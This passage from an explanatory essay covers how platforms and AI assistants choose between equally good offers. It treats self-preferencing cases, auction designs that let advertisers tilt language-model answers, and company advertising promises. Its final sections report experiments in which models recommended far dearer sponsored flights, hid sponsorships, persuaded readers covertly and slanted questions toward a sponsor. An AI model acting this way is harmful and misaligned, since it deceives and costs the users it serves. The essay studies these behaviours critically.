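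An earlier investigation by the news organisation The Markup, *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021), came closer to showing a loss. It covered about 3,500 popular searches. Amazon's brands and products sold only on Amazon made up about 6% of the products but took the top place about 20% of the time, often above competitors with higher ratings. Ratings are only a rough guide to quality, though, so the same doubt about unmeasured differences applies.

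### Kakao Mobility and the nearest taxi

Kakao Mobility runs Kakao T, South Korea's dominant taxi app. Both independent drivers and drivers in Kakao Mobility's own taxi franchise, who pay the company fees, can take calls through the app. Each call goes to one driver, and the passenger doesn't see which other taxis were nearby.

In February 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission found that Kakao had adjusted its dispatch program to favour the franchise. The commission ordered the company to change the program and fined it, later setting the fine at 27.1 billion won, about $20 million.

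The Korean case involved two different rules. Until April 2020, a franchise taxi that could reach the passenger within a set number of minutes got the call even if an independent taxi was closer. This is a tolerance rule like the one for the kettle shops, but in minutes rather than cents. If the limit were six minutes, a franchise taxi five minutes away would beat an independent one a minute away, making the passenger wait four minutes longer. Because the limit applied to the total wait and not to the difference between the taxis, the rule could favour a franchise taxi that was clearly worse for the passenger.

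Kakao then began prioritizing drivers who accepted a large share of the calls offered to them. According to the regulator, franchise drivers accepted roughly 70% to 80% of calls and independent drivers about 10%, so franchise drivers still got priority. The regulator considered the comparison unfair because the app assigned calls to franchise drivers automatically, without showing the destination, while independent drivers saw the destination and could turn down trips that paid badly.

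Kakao defended the second rule as good for passengers. A taxi two minutes away is of little use if the driver refuses the trip, and each refusal adds a delay. This is a better argument than most platforms have for favouring their own service, because the criterion measures something passengers care about. The argument is much weaker for the earlier rule.

The Seoul High Court ruled for Kakao in May 2025 and cancelled both the fine and the order, though the regulator could appeal to the Supreme Court. The case shows how hard it can be to tell favouritism from a reasonable criterion that the platform's own service scores well on. A fairer test might have compared how reliably franchise and independent drivers accepted calls when neither could see the destination.

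### When favouring your own product helps the user

In each of these cases the platform could say that favouring its own product improved its service, and this is sometimes true. A search page that shows hotel prices saves people from opening several websites. A platform may also know more about its own products than about anyone else's. Amazon can check whether a kettle is in its own warehouse, but it may not know that a seller who ships its own kettles sold the last one an hour ago.

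The FTC accepted an argument of this kind in January 2013, when it closed an investigation into Google's search results. It found that Google could plausibly justify the changes to its results page as improvements for users, even if they had also hurt some competitors. European authorities looked at much the same conduct and came to the opposite conclusion.

EU competition law allows an efficiency defence, but the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and that it couldn't have achieved them in a less restrictive way. The second condition is hard to meet if rivals could have had the same box or button. In July 2026, *Google Android* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on Google for practices that included making phone manufacturers install its search app. Google had not shown that people used its search engine only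 because it was better. The Digital Markets Act has no general efficiency defence.

This strictness can hurt users, because a gatekeeper may find it easier to remove a useful feature than to open it to rivals. Google says this is already happening in Europe. Opening a feature can also be expensive, because the platform may have to check prices and availability from hundreds of companies it doesn't control.

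But the efficiency defence is weakest when offers tie. If Amazon's kettle is more likely to arrive on time than another seller's, the offers aren't equal, and Amazon can count reliability as a criterion for every seller. If the offers still tie after Amazon has counted everything that matters to the shopper, choosing its own doesn't make the purchase any better. Amazon may have other reasons to choose it, such as earning back what it spent on its warehouses, but those benefit Amazon rather than the shopper.

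A complaint about a tie-break will usually fail under a law that requires harm to consumers, because the shopper lost nothing on that purchase. To succeed, the complainant would have to show that the practice weakened rivals or raised prices over time, as some economic models of steering predict. A rule like the airline one avoids this difficulty because it prohibits using ownership to decide the order, whatever the result.

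### An assistant that gives one answer

Most of these rules would not apply to a new shopping assistant with a small market share. EU competition law on self-preferencing covers only dominant companies, and the Digital Markets Act covers only gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds that include 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. The Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the Commission designated none in 2023.

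The rule would still cover a designated assistant that gives only one answer, because the Act's definition of ranking applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". When an assistant names a single shop, the user sees no others, so the choice matters more than it did on Google's results page, where a link in third place still got some clicks.

Equal prominence, however, is hard to apply to an agent that makes purchases. Google can show two hotel sites side by side in the same kind of box, but an agent buying one kettle has to choose one shop. For tied offers, equal treatment could mean giving each shop the same chance of getting the order, or choosing by a criterion unrelated to who profits.

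The Commission's reasoning about partners applies more directly to assistants. PPC Land reports that the Commission objected to rivals having to become Google's business partners to get equal prominence when there was no justification for the requirement. That turned them into suppliers to Google's own service. If an assistant with gatekeeper status runs its own shopping service and favors shops connected to its checkout, a rival service could make the same objection. The assistant's owner could reply that the assistant needs the connection to place orders safely. That might justify buying only from connected shops, but it would be a poor justification for recommending only those shops to a user who plans to buy the kettle in person.

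The original kettle case, however, isn't self-preferencing, because the deployer doesn't own Alder. The ban on a gatekeeper favouring its own services would not obviously apply, although the requirement of fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions might. The airline rule would have covered Alder's fee more clearly, because paying to be a co-host made an airline's position depend on its identity. If a rule for assistants mentioned only the deployer's own products, a deployer could easily avoid it by taking a commission on another company's products.

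Consumer law can apply to an assistant of any size. EU law requires traders to disclose clearly when someone has paid for a higher ranking in search results. A user's request for a kettle resembles a search, but it is less clear whether an order placed by an agent counts as a search result.

There may be good reasons to treat small assistants more leniently. If one assistant with 1% of the market always buys from Alder, Birch can still reach the other 99% of shoppers, provided the other assistants choose differently. But hundreds of small companies might build assistants on the same model. If that model favours its maker's products, all of those assistants could choose them over equally good alternatives, even though none of the companies is dominant.

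## Advertising in language model answers: proposals and products

An airline could pay for a better line on a booking screen, but a language model's answer has no fixed positions to sell. The model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so nobody knows in advance where a shop's name will appear, or whether it will. Companies have mostly avoided this problem by selling space outside the answer, according to *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Since 2023, though, researchers have designed auctions that let advertisers pay to change the answer itself. These designs are specific enough to calculate how a payment would affect a choice between equally good options.

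### Bidding on the next word

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these auctions. Each advertiser supplies a bid and its own language model, set up to write in that advertiser's favour. The auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighting each model by its share of the total bids, and draws a token from the result. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

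Suppose the text so far reads "You can buy this kettle from". Alder's model gives "Alder" a 90% chance of being the next word and "Birch" a 10% chance, and Birch's model does the reverse. With equal bids, each name has a 50% chance. If Alder bids $3 and Birch $1, Alder's model gets three quarters of the weight, and the chance of "Alder" rises to 70%.

To set the payment, the auction computes which word the same random draw would have produced if Alder had bid nothing. If the word would have been the same, Alder pays nothing. Otherwise, Alder pays the lowest bid that would have changed the word.

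*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) illustrates a weakness of paying by the word. In its example, an airline pays for each word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then loses the bidding for the next word, which would have been its name.

Dütting and colleagues intended the auction for a space set aside for commercial content, such as a joint advertisement for an airline and a resort. None of the competing models represents the user, which is fine when the user knows the space is an advertisement. If a deployer ran the same auction over a whole answer, the user's interests would have no influence on the result unless the deployer entered its own model and gave it some weight.

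### Buying a place among the sources

Many assistants look things up before they answer. A search program finds passages that match the request and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, kept the procedure but had the search program retrieve advertisements. For each sentence or paragraph, the auction picks one advertisement at random, and the model works it into the text. An advertisement's chance of selection is

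bid × relevance / (the sum of bid × relevance over all advertisements).

In one test, a user asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Two of the four advertisers, BookHaven and Velora, bid the same amount, but BookHaven's relevance is 0.87 and Velora's is 0.36. BookHaven therefore has a 54% chance of being selected, compared with 22% for Velora.

When two shops are equally relevant, only their bids matter. If Alder bids $2 and Birch bids $1, Alder wins two thirds of the time. If Birch bids nothing, Alder wins every sale, even with a bid of one cent. The tolerance rule for the kettle shops had the same defect.

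"Relevance" here means the chance that a user clicks on the advertisement, not how well the product suits them. If people are more likely to click on a well-known brand, Alder could count as more relevant than Birch even when the two offers are equally good. Alder would then win more often than Birch at equal bids.

This auction also has to put an advertisement in every segment. One sample answer starts with a novel about social injustice and ends by recommending a coffee shop. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) addresses this by letting unpaid content compete for the same place. An advertisement's minimum bid rises as its relevance falls. If the minimum is $1 at a relevance of 0.8, it is $4 at a relevance of 0.2.

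That should keep most of the coffee ads out of the book recommendations, but it does little when two shops are equally relevant, because both face the same minimum and the higher bidder has the better chance above it. Han and Dai measure quality by how similar an answer is in meaning to the one the model would have given without advertisements. An answer that sends the user to Alder may differ from one that sends them to Birch by a single word, so the two would get nearly the same quality score.

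### Tilting the whole answer

Soumalias and colleagues auction influence over complete answers. In their system, MOSAIC, a model first writes a set of candidate answers, typically up to 20. Each advertiser reports how much each candidate is worth to it. The system then picks one candidate at random, with odds that depend on how much advertisers value it and how likely the model was to write it without their influence.

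The lottery aims to make the advertisers' total value as high as possible, minus a penalty for departing from the unpaid model. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With enough candidates, the chance of each answer approaches

P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(v/τ) / Z.

P₀ is the probability that the model would give this answer without advertisers' influence, v is the answer's total value to the advertisers, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The deployer chooses τ, and a larger τ keeps answers closer to those the model would give without that influence.

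Suppose an answer is worth v to Alder if it names Alder, and worth nothing to any advertiser otherwise. If v/τ is 1, the formula multiplies the weight of every answer that names Alder by e, about 2.72. An answer naming Alder that had a 50% chance now has a weight of 1.36 against 0.5 for the alternative, so its chance rises to 73%. One that had a 5% chance now has a weight of 0.136 against 0.95, so its chance rises to 12.5%.

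| Chance of naming Alder without payment | Chance when v/τ = 1 | Extra mentions per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 38% | 62.5% | 24.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

The same value to the advertiser therefore changes about three times as many answers when the model starts evenly split as when it starts with Alder at 5%. The shift is largest when Alder starts at about 38%. Raising Alder to 95% requires a v/τ of 2.9 from an even split and 5.9 from 5%.

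Zhao and colleagues proved a related result for small changes in a bid. In their auction, a slightly higher bid improves performance in proportion to the variance of the outcome. If the outcome is whether the answer names Alder, and p is the probability that it does, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. A small increase in the bid therefore has about five times as much influence at 50% as at 5%.

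Ties are attractive to advertisers mainly because there are many more mentions to gain. Each extra mention is not much cheaper. Suppose an advertiser values a mention at $2, τ is also $2, and no rival bids. Under MOSAIC's payment rule, it would pay an average of 22 cents per request in the tied case and 9 cents in the 5% case, or about 96 cents and $1.14 respectively for each extra mention.

Birch also loses by staying out, since its chance of being mentioned falls from 50% to 27% when Alder pays. If Birch joins the auction and also values a mention at $2, the two effects cancel and each shop's chance returns to 50%. But each shop now pays the deployer about 24 cents per request, for a total of about 48 cents.

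### An undecided model and an indifferent user

The formula has no term for the user's benefit. It uses P₀ instead, on the assumption that the unpaid model's answers are meant to be helpful. But P₀ is only the probability that the model writes a given answer, which can differ from how good that answer is. A model trained on a thousand pages about Alder and two about Birch may name Alder 95% of the time even if the shops are equally good. It may also name two hotels equally often even though one is much worse, because its training data did not include the reviews.

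In the hotel case, the model has no information about which hotel is better for the user, but the auction works as if the user had no preference. The penalty for moving an even split all the way to one side is 0.69τ per answer. It is the same for two identical kettles, where the user loses nothing, as for the two hotels, where the user loses a good night's sleep. To protect users, a deployer would have to add a separate measure of what each option is worth to them.

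Such an auction is well suited to shopping questions. Soumalias and colleagues tested theirs on questions such as how to learn a musical instrument online, which the unpaid model usually answered without naming any brand. When that model wrote the candidates, there was almost no difference between them for the lottery to act on, and advertisers gained no measurable value. The researchers had to name the advertisers in the prompt to get candidates that mentioned them. A user who asks where to buy a kettle needs the name of a shop, so the candidates would already name plenty of them.

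### Designs from 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals mostly keep the exponential formula but change where they apply it. The simplest alternative is to instruct the model to mention a sponsor, but the model may leave the brand out or get its name wrong.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, return to bidding on each token but add a penalty for deviating from the model without advertising. Their system keeps a running estimate of which advertiser would value the answer most. For each token, it picks an advertiser at random, weighted by that estimate, draws the token from a version of the model tilted toward that advertiser, and updates the estimate. When the answer is complete, the system draws a winner from the final estimate, who gets the link and is the only advertiser that pays.

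They compared the system with MOSAIC and several simpler methods on questions about workouts, holidays and cars. The system scored 0.83 for revenue on their scale, against 0.53 for MOSAIC, and 66.5 for answer quality, against 60.4. Answers written by the unpaid model scored only 53 or 54 for quality. The quality scale combines relevance and fluency with how natural and accurate the advertisement is, which probably puts answers without an advertisement at a disadvantage. A high quality score is therefore weak evidence that users were pointed to the right product.

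*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a pure tie-break. The model writes normally until it begins a sponsor's name on its own. The system then raises the probability of the tokens that would complete the name, using the same exponential formula, and stops once the name is complete or the text has gone another way. The researchers trained a small added program to set the size of the increase at each step, and to make it slight where the text already leans toward the sponsor.

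In one example, a user searches for herbal supplements for bloating. The answer lists a sponsored product, Enzymedica BeanAssist, among its recommendations and mentions it again under "Tips". The printed answer does not mark the product as paid for. A competing method puts its sponsored product in a separate promotional sentence, which Lin and colleagues treat as a flaw because it reads like an advertisement.

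Another language model graded the answers. On search-style questions, the four older methods scored between 35 and 38 out of 90 for trust, which covers credibility and absence of bias, while versions of AdSteer scored between 77 and 84. The scores reflect only how the answers read. An answer that recommends the sponsor's product in a neutral tone will seem less biased than one with an obvious plug, even if payment influenced both equally.

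Zhao and colleagues build the auction into the model's training. The model receives the bids along with the user's request, and training rewards answers in proportion to the bids and the clicks they are likely to bring. The trained model then produces an answer with the advertising already in it in a single pass. This takes less computation than writing 20 candidates, but an investigator would find no written instruction to favour Alder. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes auctioning how strongly the model's internal workings amplify a brand.

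### Writing the answer before selling the advertisements

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose a system in which the model first writes an answer with no advertising in it. Advertisers then compete to place finished advertisements between the answer's sentences, and the system may not change the answer's wording. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the user's conversation.

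Separating the two steps lets the deployer check advertisements in advance and label each one. Xu and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's policy that an advertisement is deceptive if it misleads people into thinking the message is independent. In their April 2025 survey of 48 people, 4% found advertisements in language model answers acceptable, 65% found them unacceptable, and many worried about hidden influence. The sample is small, and people may object less once they are used to advertisements that pay for a free service.

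The designs give quite different results for the same tie. Suppose the two kettle shops are equally relevant, the unpaid model names each half the time, and Alder values a mention at $2 and bids that amount. In the first row, each shop's own model names only that shop, and in the third, τ is $2.

| Where payment enters | Alder's chance if Birch bids nothing | Alder's chance if Birch bids $1 |
|---|---|---|
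| Each token (Dütting and colleagues) | 100% | 67% |
| The retrieved advertisement (Hajiaghayi and colleagues) | 100% | 67% |
| The whole answer (Soumalias and colleagues) | 73% | 62% |
| After the answer is finished (Xu and colleagues) | 50% | 50% |

The last row holds only if the deployer keeps the two steps separate. A model trained on which answers bring in the most advertising money could learn to write answers that suit advertisers before any auction begins. It is also unclear how the design would work for an agent that places the order itself, because there may be no text for the user to read and nowhere to put an advertisement.

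A deployer has a commercial reason to prefer influencing choices between equally good options to influencing other choices. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that has to balance advertising revenue against the usefulness of its answers, which falls when a sponsored comparison favours a product that fits the user less well. In a true tie, the platform gets the revenue without making its answers less useful, though it still risks losing users' trust if they find out.

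### Instant Checkout and the order of sellers

In products released so far, the question of how an AI chooses between equally good options has come up with checkout features. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it said that merchants' fees did not influence "ChatGPT's product results", but its factors for ranking sellers of the same product included "whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

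The two statements are compatible because they describe different steps. ChatGPT first chose which products to show, and OpenAI said that "Instant Checkout items are not preferred" in that choice. It then ranked the sellers of each product, and Instant Checkout was a factor in that ranking, as Fortune also reported in *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). A user who has already decided on a particular kettle needs only the second step.

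OpenAI said it considered these factors "to optimize the user experience", and there is a good case that they did improve it. Someone who buys inside the chat can use a saved card and avoid an unfamiliar website. If Alder offers that and Birch doesn't, their offers are not quite equal, and the assistant is right to consider that. The new list was also better in other ways. Before Instant Checkout, ChatGPT mostly showed sellers in the order set by outside data companies and did not reorder them by price, shipping or returns policy, according to Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants*.

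The case that the list favoured fee-payers is just as simple, because only sellers with the feature brought OpenAI a fee. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* noted that a merchant with the feature might rank higher. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its ranking factors. If the feature counted for no more than a few cents' difference in price, it would have mattered mainly when sellers were nearly tied, but that may be common among shops that sell the same kettle.

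One could separate the two explanations by checking how ChatGPT ranked a seller whose checkout was equally quick but earned OpenAI nothing. If that seller got the same credit in the ranking, convenience would be the reason. No such seller seems to have existed, because buying inside the chat meant using Instant Checkout.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. The company said it would now let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Shopify merchants, for example, would complete sales in their own online stores, which open in a browser inside the app. This change removes most of the convenience that had justified ranking one seller above another.

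The March announcement encouraged merchants to send ChatGPT their product data directly, and named Target, Best Buy and Wayfair among those already doing so. A shop that sends nothing could lose what would otherwise be a tie because ChatGPT has less information about its offer. The announcement did not include a new list of ranking factors. ChatGPT Wallet could also raise the earlier question again if the ranking takes account of which shops accept it.

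### What the companies promise about advertisements

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. The test began in the United States the next month, for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. The advertisements were labeled and appeared below the answer, visibly separate from it. OpenAI selected them partly based on the subject of the conversation.

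Read literally, this promise covers ties. If Alder's advertising budget led ChatGPT to name Alder instead of an equally good Birch, an advertiser would have influenced the answer. But the promise doesn't cover sales commissions or checkout features, the two kinds of payment most like Alder's $2, because neither is an advertisement. OpenAI's statement about Instant Checkout fees covered commissions, but only for that product. The promise also rules out advertiser influence as a way to settle ties but doesn't specify what ChatGPT uses instead, and users can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it.

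The advertisement itself can still sway the user's choice between the two shops. If the answer names both and an advertisement for Alder appears underneath, more people will probably buy from Alder. This is ordinary advertising, which the user can see.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, saying that Claude would remain free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on its answers, and no product placements that users had not asked for. This rules out an advertiser paying to have Claude choose its product over an equally good one in an answer. The promise is less clear about purchases, because Anthropic also said it was interested in having Claude buy and book things for people, as long as the user, not an advertiser, started the process. If a user asked Claude to order a kettle, a commission from the shop would not obviously break that rule.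 The promise also covers only Anthropic's own product, so a travel site that builds its assistant on a Claude model would have to make its own promises.

Google has the most advertising in AI answers. It began showing advertisements with AI Overviews in 2024 and started testing them in AI Mode in 2025, with a "Sponsored" label. Google has long said that buying advertisements does not improve a website's position in its unpaid results. In a list of links, this means that two equally relevant pages should not change places because one of their owners advertises. It is less clear what the policy means for a generated sentence that names only one shop. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that there were no plans for advertising in Gemini, Google's separate assistant. A product without advertisements may still earn money from sales.

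Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried a different format in November 2024. Brands could sponsor a follow-up question that appeared beside an answer, and Perplexity promised that its own system would write the reply, with no editing by the brand. Sponsorship could still influence the subject of the reply. If Alder sponsors the question "What makes Alder a good place to buy a kettle?", the reply can be entirely accurate without mentioning Birch. In February 2026, Perplexity was reported to be phasing out advertising because it feared users would stop trusting its answers. Ending sponsored questions would stop brands from influencing replies this way, but it would not reveal how Perplexity chooses between two equally good shops.

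## Experiments in which models are told to favour a sponsor

Users can't read the instructions that a company gives its assistant, but researchers can write similar instructions and test how a model responds. Several groups have done this, some with simulated customers and some with real ones. In most of these experiments the options were not equally good, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model chooses when they are.

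### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as assistants on a flight booking website. Their instructions named three sponsoring airlines and mildly encouraged the model to favour them. In one version, the researchers asked the model to "prioritize displaying" the sponsors' flights. In another, they wrote that company guidelines recommended favouring the sponsors. No version included an order to recommend a sponsor or hide the sponsorship.

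A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two. The sponsor's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned step by step before answering) and customer type (well-off or not). They chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a bias toward one airline would not be mistaken for a bias toward sponsors.

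All but five of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight, naming its airline. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsor's flight anyway and, when it did, how often it failed to disclose the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Brought up the sponsor's flight during a booking | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
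|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover the different reasoning settings and types of customer. The paper's text gives rates of 28% and 50% for Claude 4.5 Opus bringing up the sponsor's flight, but these don't match its table of results. Newer models have since superseded all five.

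The sponsor's flight cost the customer at least $500 more, so none of these choices was between equally good options. Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight in the second experiment an "equivalent", but its price came from the same range, so it too was about twice as expensive.

A model that recommends the sponsor when this costs the customer $750 would probably also do so when it costs nothing. Grok-4.1 Fast would therefore probably send most tied bookings to the sponsor. The low rate for Claude 4.5 Opus is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the sponsorship altogether, and then the sponsor would gain nothing in a tie. But it may have 
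avoided the sponsor only because of the higher price, and a tie would remove that reason.

Other results from the same paper support the second explanation. When the sponsors were payday lenders and the customer was in financial trouble, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at most 1% of the time, while the other nine models in that test did so more than 60% of the time. But Claude mentioned an unnecessary study service in 25% of answers to maths questions and the more expensive flight in more than half of bookings. The tasks and instructions differ too much for a firm conclusion, but Claude seems to have resisted most when the customer had the most to lose, and a customer choosing between equally good options has nothing to lose.

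Wu and colleagues found no false statements by the models about price, duration or stops, and Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro always gave the price when they mentioned the sponsor's flight. A customer could therefore see that the flight was a bad deal without knowing about the sponsorship. If the two flights were equally good, there would be no price difference to make the customer suspicious.

The disclosure rates are less certain than the rest, because another language model graded the replies. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, and had three models grade the same 1,000 replies. One grader marked 5% of them as having undisclosed sponsorship, while the other two marked 33% and 34%. Estimates of how often the assistant had recommended the more expensive flight also varied, at 47%, 65% and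 71%. By all three graders' counts, models still often favoured the sponsor, which is the main result.

### Whether the size of the fee matters

In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models what commission the site would earn on a sponsor's ticket (1%, 10% or 20%) and how much money the customer had. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was small or inconsistent. This may be partly because some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more.

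Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Commission | Customer has $500 | Customer has $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 93% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |

A 1% commission on a $1,350 ticket is $13.50, and the customer pays about $750 more for that ticket than for the other. To recommend it by weighing the deployer's dollars against the user's, the model would have to value a dollar of commission more than 50 times as much as a dollar of the customer's money. More likely, the model wasn't weighing the two amounts at all. Its instructions were to favour certain airlines, and it did so unless the customer seemed unable to afford the more expensive ticket.

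If models treat ties the same way, a seller that the instructions name as a sponsor might win them as easily with a one-cent fee as with a $2 fee, though neither paper tested this.

Instructions to put the customer first had mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment, a similar instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate of recommending the sponsor from 45% to 26%. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly couldn't use it to choose between two flights that served the customer equally well.

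### Books that were no worse on average

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to testing equally good options by choosing the sponsored products at random. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 popular titles, priced from $2.99 to $10. A program randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no worse than the others on average, and someone who ignored sponsorship would pick one about 20% of the time.

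The researchers divided the readers into five groups of about 400:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page with sponsored books in the top two of its ten places.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions for all.
- **Persuasion:** the same chatbot, with instructions to push the sponsored book and not to reveal that it was doing so.
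- **Labelled persuasion:** a chatbot that pushed the sponsored book, but with a "Sponsored" label on the book and a warning in advance.
- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored book subtly enough that nobody would notice.

Afterwards, readers could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again.

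| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Suspected bias | Kept the book before being told | Kept it after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

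Placement alone had little effect. The expected figure was 20%, so the 22.4% for search could easily be due to chance. The 26.8% for chat was above the expected figure, but not clearly above the figure for search. This is probably because readers still chose for themselves. They could swipe through all five books in a few seconds, and nothing in the descriptions favoured the first. Similarly, in Ursu's hotel data, position affected which hotels people clicked on but not whether they then booked.

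Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that AI agents look at more listings than people do, and that a low rank has less effect on whether an agent looks at a listing than on whether a person does. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they ran at a low reasoning effort. Wadi and Ma suggest that a product's displayed details may matter more to agents than its place in the list. When two offers have the same details, though, position may be one of the few remaining differences that could affect the choice.

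The chatbots persuaded readers mainly through how they described the books. They used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books and wrote an average of 67 more words about them. They also attached more caveats to the other books, but they rarely made outright false claims. Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives, although this is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics.

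The chatbot tried to make one book seem better than another, whereas breaking a tie means choosing between books the reader already likes equally. An assistant that must present two equally good kettles could also make one seem better by giving Alder's a paragraph and Birch's a line.

The label made no clear difference, since the gap between 61.2% and 55.5% could be chance. AI shopping agents may react more strongly than people. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites work by Allouah and colleagues in which agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" and favoured those the platform endorsed. When products are equally good, an honest label could therefore lose a seller the sale, while an endorsement from the platform could win it.

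Few readers detected the bias. About 11% suspected bias even when the chatbot or search page only reordered the books, so the 14.6% who suspected it under concealed persuasion may reflect little more than ordinary suspicion. Salvi and colleagues also asked people who suspected bias which books the system had favoured, and scored everyone else as zero. Accuracy was about 3% for search placement, 4% for chat placement, 18% for persuasion, 35% for labelled persuasion and 10% for concealed persuasion. The few who noticed ordinary persuasion usually named the right books, about 80% of which were sponsored.

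### Whether the readers lost anything

Choosing the sponsored books at random made them equal to the others on average, but not for each reader. Suppose the five books on the screen are worth $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 to someone. The sponsored one is worth $3 on average, so a reader who would have found the $5 book loses an average of $2 by taking the sponsored one instead. A reader who can't judge the books from their descriptions, and so would have picked at random, loses nothing on average.

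Readers in the three persuasion groups kept their books at least as often as the others, and the differences between groups could be chance. This was still true after they learned which books were sponsored. This suggests that persuasion didn't lead many readers to books they liked much less, because more of them should then have taken the dollar.

This supports the argument that steering can be harmless, but the evidence is limited. About two thirds of the readers preferred $1 to their book, and the test can't show how much worse off steering left them. The chatbot's praise may also have made some readers value a book more than they would after reading it.

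Some readers did object once they knew. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 who had kept their book now took the dollar, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search group. The book was the same, but they may have resented the steering, which would fit the view that people are entitled to advice free of a conflict of interest even when the result is good. Or they may have kept the book because the chatbot praised it, then reasonably stopped believing the praise. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

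Zac and Gal found a more obvious loss when the instruction concerned price. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. People who used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items spent, on average, over a euro more than people who used ordinary search. The steered shoppers bought items with no better customer ratings and did not notice the steering. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's choices leave its users no worse off.

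### Choosing the question

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (September 2026), the simulation of steering through questions, used two programs. One asked a simulated customer a single question, and the other used the answer to recommend one of two products or neither. Only the first was told which product was sponsored.

In 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsor's product 40% of the time after a neutral question. The rate was also 40% when the questioner knew that the platform would benefit from the sale but was told to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strongest feature and leave out its rival's.

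These percentages understate the change, because in eight of the 40 cases the customer could afford neither product. In the other 32, the recommender chose the sponsor's product 16 times after a neutral question and 28 times after a slanted one. All 12 changed recommendations were worse for the customer.

One example compares two pairs of headphones, A at $103 and B at $114. They have the same battery life, but B is much more comfortable and A is much better on another feature. When the questioner asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, the recommender picks B even for a customer who cares most about that other feature.

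Which question the assistant asks can also affect whether two products look equal. If it asks only about battery life, the two pairs appear to differ only in price, by $11. With a tolerance of $15, they would count as a near-tie and the assistant would apply the deployer's tie-break rule, even though most customers would strongly prefer one pair.

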